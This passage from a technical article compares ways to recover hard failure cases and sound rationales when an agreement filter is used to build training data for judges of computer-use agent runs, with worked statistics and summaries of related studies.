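| Other successes | 35% | 42% | 35% | 35% |

Weighting by outcome restores the original split of 43% successes and 57% failures, but mostly by adding weight to easy failures, which were already overrepresented in the filtered data. Hard failures remain scarce, and to correct this the developer must give each one a weight of about 5.8 ($198/34$), compared with 1.04 for the other failures.

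Large weights make the data less informative because a few runs dominate. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which equals the actual number of runs when all the weights $w_i$ are equal. The filter leaves about 400 failures. With the weights that restore the hard ones, they carry roughly as much information as 216 equally weighted failures.

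Reweighting also cannot recover a kind of run that the filter always removes, because no examples of it remain to weight. The 34 surviving hard failures are the ones GPT-4o labeled correctly, and they may be quite different from the 164 it missed. Counting each survivor 5.8 times increases its influence on the judge's training but adds no information about the missed runs.

The rationales for these 34 runs are also doubtful. The earlier estimate of sound reasoning, $g = s + f - 1$, is only 8% on the hard runs. By that simple model, about half of the 34 rejections were correct only by luck, and reweighting increases their influence along with that of the others.

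If the developer estimates $r$ separately for every run, the weights also undo the filter's main benefit, which is reducing the share of wrong labels. Suppose again that the annotator is right 81% of the time and the checker 90%, with independent errors. The annotator matches correct labels 81% of the time and wrong labels 19% of the time, so runs with wrong labels receive weights of 5.3 and runs with correct labels receive 1.2. The filter lowers the share of wrong labels from 10% to 2.5%, and exact weights raise it back to 10%.

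### Asking the annotator again

Instead of giving extra weight to the few hard runs that survive, a developer can try to save more of them by requesting several annotations per run. If GPT-4o matched the label of each hard failure with a 17.2% chance on every attempt, eight attempts would save

$$1 - (1 - 0.172)^8 = 78\%$$

of them, or about 154 runs instead of 34. The cost is modest if the developer repeats only the failed attempts. Seven more tries on the 194 discarded runs are at most 1,358 calls, about a third more than the first pass over all 1,019 runs.

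The calculation assumes that every hard failure is equally difficult for GPT-4o. It probably recognizes some nearly every time and others almost never, as the low flip rates measured on OSReward also suggest. If verdicts on hard failures flip 9% of the time, and GPT-4o is right half the time on the uncertain ones, then 18% of hard failures are uncertain and GPT-4o always gets another 8% right. Eight attempts would then save only about 26% of hard failures. Verdicts on hard failures probably flip more often than average, so the real figure may lie between 26% and 78%.

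Each additional attempt also adds a chance of a lucky match. If GPT-4o cannot correctly explain a hard failure but still rejects it 10% of the time, that run has a 57% chance of passing the filter within eight attempts ($1 - 0.9^8$), with an unsound rationale. Requiring at least three matching verdicts out of eight would lower that chance to 4%. But the stricter rule would again remove many hard runs, because a hard failure with a 17.2% chance per attempt would pass only about 15% of the time, slightly less often than with a single attempt.

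*Self-Taught Evaluators* suggests that repeated attempts can still help. Wang and colleagues gave a model 15 attempts at judging each pair of chatbot responses. Over five rounds of training, the judge's accuracy on the hard chat questions of RewardBench, a test for such judges, rose from 58.9% to 84.2%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat questions fell from 97.6% to 96.6%. They suggest that their training data may have focused the judge on harder examples. They had also selected difficult requests from the start, so the repeated attempts may explain only part of the gain. *DART-Math* provides clearer evidence that extra attempts at hard problems help, but in mathematics, where answers rarely match by chance.

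### Showing the annotator the label

An annotator that is told the outcome can explain almost any run. *STaR* introduced this idea as a hint step called rationalization. Applying it to trajectories takes one more call per discarded run and could recover nearly all the hard failures. For example, telling GPT-4o that the search-engine run failed could lead it to look for the unclicked confirmation button.

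Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, had a language model explain the answers to Chinese text-classification tasks, with and without the correct label in the prompt, and two people scored samples of the explanations. Including the correct label clearly improved the explanations, but including a wrong one made them redundant and incoherent. An annotator that receives the checker's label will therefore also try to justify the checker's mistakes. Even with correct labels, some explanations ended in a different answer, so Shi and colleagues still had to filter and revise them.

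The other danger is that the model invents an explanation for a run whose screenshots don't settle the outcome. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the explaining model abstain. The system improves a model that judges code changes by rewriting its prompt. A second model, the "teacher", receives the judge's input and the outcome, and either explains the outcome from that input or sets the example aside.

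In one test, a coding agent had written 85 patches, 13 of which failed hidden tests. The teacher abstained on 12 of the 13 failures and on none of the 72 successes. Its stated reason each time was that the patch reads as correct and only the hidden tests expose the failure. This seems fair, because when two teams of engineers reviewed 25 such failures without knowing the outcome, one team did not call 23 of them incorrect and the other did not call 22 of them incorrect.

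But abstaining distorts the data in much the same way as a lenient annotator does. In this test, it would reduce the share of failures from 15% to about 1%. The training data for the same task had also lost most of its failures, and the judge trained on it caught only 5 of the 13 failures. Shahidi and colleagues recommend treating frequent abstentions as a sign that the judge needs better input, not a better prompt. For a computer-use judge, that could mean providing the relevant settings file along with the screenshots.

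The developers also tested whether the teacher could find wrong labels by flipping a quarter of the labels on 185 code changes. Merged changes counted as successes and abandoned ones as failures, even if they were drafts that no code reviewer had seen. The teacher set aside 13 of the 24 successes mislabeled as failures, but also 16 of the 73 correctly labeled failures. It kept 19 of the 22 failures mislabeled as successes. The share of wrong labels fell only from 25% to 20%. The developers had instructed the teacher to protect good changes, so a different prompt might change which labels it sets aside.

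It is harder to tell whether the explanations the teacher did write were true. The engineers also reviewed 11 failures that the teacher had explained, and each team missed 10 of them. The teacher may have invented the defects, or knowing the outcome may have helped it find real ones. Four of the five claims that could be checked mechanically were correct, which favors the second possibility, but the sample is very small.

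### Reviewing the disagreements

When the annotator and the checker disagree about success or failure, one of them must be wrong, and a human reviewer can find out which. The reviewer needs the full set of screenshots, the checker's script and, if possible, the final state of the machine. With only the information the annotator had, the reviewer may miss the same invisible failures that the engineers in the *AutoRefine* study missed.

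The result determines what to do with the run:

- If the annotator was wrong, the reviewer corrects the verdict and the rationale, and a hard case returns to the training set.
- If the checker was wrong, the reviewer corrects the label and can often keep the original annotation. Repairing the script also fixes the labels of other runs of the same task.
- If the instruction is ambiguous or the evidence is gone, the run stays out, and the developer counts it separately.

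A random sample is enough to estimate how common each case is. The earlier estimates for independent errors put the checker at fault in about a third of disagreements in one scenario and about half in the other. A sample of 100 gives an estimate within nine or ten percentage points, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. The developer should also review some runs that *passed* the filter, because the annotator and the checker can make the same mistake. If 100 of those runs contain no wrong label, the true share of passing runs with wrong labels is probably below 3%.

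Reviewed cases can also correct the training distribution, which reweighting alone could not do. In the OSReward example, the filter discards 194 annotations, 164 of them for hard failures. If the developer reviews a random 50, about 42 will be hard failures, and each reviewed run can be weighted to represent 3.9 discarded runs. The training set then has about 76 hard failures instead of 34, including the kinds that GPT-4o always misses. The effective number of failures is about 305, compared with 216 for reweighting without review. At OSReward's 47 minutes per run, the 50 reviews would take about 39 hours. Reviewing all of the estimated 90 runs that SEAgent's filter removed would have taken about 70 hours at the same rate.

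Several teams have reviewed disagreements instead of deleting them. Shi and colleagues compared existing dataset labels with the majority vote of three language models. They kept the examples where the two matched, as an agreement filter would, but sent the rest to human annotators.

For their citation benchmark, Leung and colleagues had six models make 1,248 decisions. The models disagreed on 378 (30%), and a human reviewer settled those and checked the unanimous ones. On the disputed cases, no model reliably matched the final label. Individual models agreed with it 38% to 85% of the time on whether a source was relevant, and 43% to 67% on whether it supported the claim. All eight judges tested scored lower on relevance in these cases, and one judge's F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.42. Leaving the disputed cases out of the benchmark would therefore have made the judges look better on relevance.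 Results on factual support were mixed, with three judges scoring higher on the disputed cases.

For *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of short texts labeled for traits of the speaker, the team had people relabel a sample with about two texts where a model disagreed with the old label for every one where it agreed. The annotators chose their labels before seeing any model output, so that it would not sway them. For the speaker's gender, the new labels nearly always matched the old ones in Japanese and Italian, but in English and Chinese they matched hardly more often than chance would predict, partly because the team had revised its guidelines. A sample like this has a much larger share of disputed cases than ordinary data, so a developer who trains on it needs to weight the examples to restore the original mix.

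Human reviewers also make mistakes. Three annotators and a senior review had already labeled the OSReward runs when Sun and colleagues re-examined 373 candidates for the hard set and found that 18 still had the wrong label. None of these teams compared a judge trained with the reviewed disagreements to one trained without them, so their work shows that review is feasible but not how much it improves a judge.

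### Selecting more hard examples

A developer with plenty of data can choose a subset with the desired mix. For *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sorted 100,000 comparisons of chatbot answers by topic, difficulty and which answer had won, then sampled from each combination. In the resulting set of 7,900 comparisons, the share of hard examples rose from 6.1% to 16.8%, while the balance between wins for the first and the second answer hardly changed.

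Yang and colleagues tested what each training stage contributed but did not test the sampling, so the benefit of the harder mix is unknown. Their method also relies on a large surplus of hard comparisons. The original data contained about 6,100, and the final set needed only about 1,300.

An agreement filter leaves no such surplus. In the OSReward example, a developer using selection alone to restore the original share of hard failures would have to keep the 34 hard ones and only about 65 of the other 365. That leaves about 99 failures, fewer than half the effective number that reweighting preserves. Selection therefore works better before annotation, when a developer can collect extra runs of the kinds that the annotator is likely to misjudge. Selection also does not improve the rationales, and it may raise the share of wrong labels, since a mislabeled run can look like a hard one.

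### Training on the label itself

Developers filter the annotations because they want rationales that agree with the labels. A judge that outputs only a verdict doesn't need rationales, so developers can train it on every labeled run, including those the annotator got wrong.

Such a judge isn't necessarily less accurate. Shi and colleagues trained language models on text-classification tasks with and without written explanations. The table shows their average accuracy on five tasks.

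| Training method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Explanation, then label | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Label, then explanation | 84.4% | 89.9% |
| Both, as separate examples with separate losses | 88.8% | 91.8% |

Shi and colleagues found that explanations lowered accuracy unless the training loss for labels and explanations was calculated separately. With a shared loss, the many words of an explanation outweigh the single label, as they can in SEAgent's long annotations. Separate losses would also let a developer apply the label loss to all runs and the explanation loss only to runs where the annotator was right. Shi and colleagues did not test this approach, and they used short texts, which require less reasoning than a trajectory with dozens of screenshots.

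Some evidence from web agents suggests that a judge doesn't need to write a rationale. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares language-model judges with "System-1" decision models, which return a score directly. On 292 AgentRewardBench runs, the best decision model ranked a random successful run above a random failed one 92% of the time, about as well as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. At one cut-off, its precision was 77.4% and its recall for successful runs was 70.7%, which implies a recall of about 90% for failed runs. The decision models were poor at detecting side effects, with F1 scores between 6.5% and 35.3%. The paper tested ready-made models, so its results don't show how well a classifier trained on a benchmark's labels would do.

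A plain classifier has two drawbacks for a system like SEAgent. It cannot identify the first wrong step, which SEAgent needs to compute its rewards. It also learns from every wrong label, because there are no annotations to compare with the checker's labels.

Reinforcement learning can train a judge to write out its reasoning without imitating an annotator's. The judge writes a rationale and a verdict, and is rewarded if the verdict matches the label. In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way to assess solutions to mathematics problems, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions for each problem. The same balance within each task would be useful for trajectories, because a judge could otherwise learn that a certain task nearly always fails and reject its runs regardless of what they contain.

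No annotator discards examples here, but the training method does. It learns from differences between several attempts at the same example, so it gets no signal when all attempts are right or all are wrong, and Duo and colleagues drop those cases. If each of eight attempts is right with probability $p$, an example contributes with probability

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is 99% for $p = 0.5$, 78% for $p = 0.172$ and 8% for $p = 0.01$. A false success that the judge almost always accepts will rarely contribute to its training. Unlike an agreement filter, this rule also drops the easiest runs. A hard run can start to contribute once the judge has improved on similar ones.

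The second training stage of OS-Shepherd had the same limit, because it used only false successes that the judge sometimes got right. Sun and colleagues saw accuracy on a held-out part of this set rise from about 70% to 77% in roughly 150 training steps. The labels came from a group of models, but benchmark labels would work the same way. Duo and colleagues offer less direct evidence, because they measured how well their model later solved problems rather than how well it judged solutions.

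Like the agreement filter, a reward based only on the verdict does not check the reasoning. A lucky guess gets the full reward, and so does a verdict that repeats the checker's mistake.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Missing hard cases | Unsound rationales | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by $1/r$ | Restores their share but adds no new cases | Gives lucky rationales on hard runs more influence | Can undo the filter's removal of wrong labels |
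| Repeated sampling | Brings back some | Admits more lucky matches | Lets more of them through |
| Showing the annotator the label | Brings back nearly all | Risks invented explanations | Produces explanations for the checker's mistakes |
| Showing the label and allowing abstention | Loses cases that the record cannot explain, mostly failures | Should reduce invented explanations | Removes some, mainly successes labeled as failures |
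| Human review of disagreements | Brings back the reviewed cases, including kinds the annotator always misses | Corrects those the reviewer reads | Finds them where the annotator disagreed; shared mistakes require a sample of kept runs |
| Stratified selection | Raises their share if the pool is large | No effect | No remedy, and may concentrate them |
| Plain classifier | Keeps all of them | Has no rationales | Learns from all of them |
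| Reinforcement learning on the verdict | Uses those the judge sometimes gets right | Rewards lucky reasoning | Rewards repeating them |
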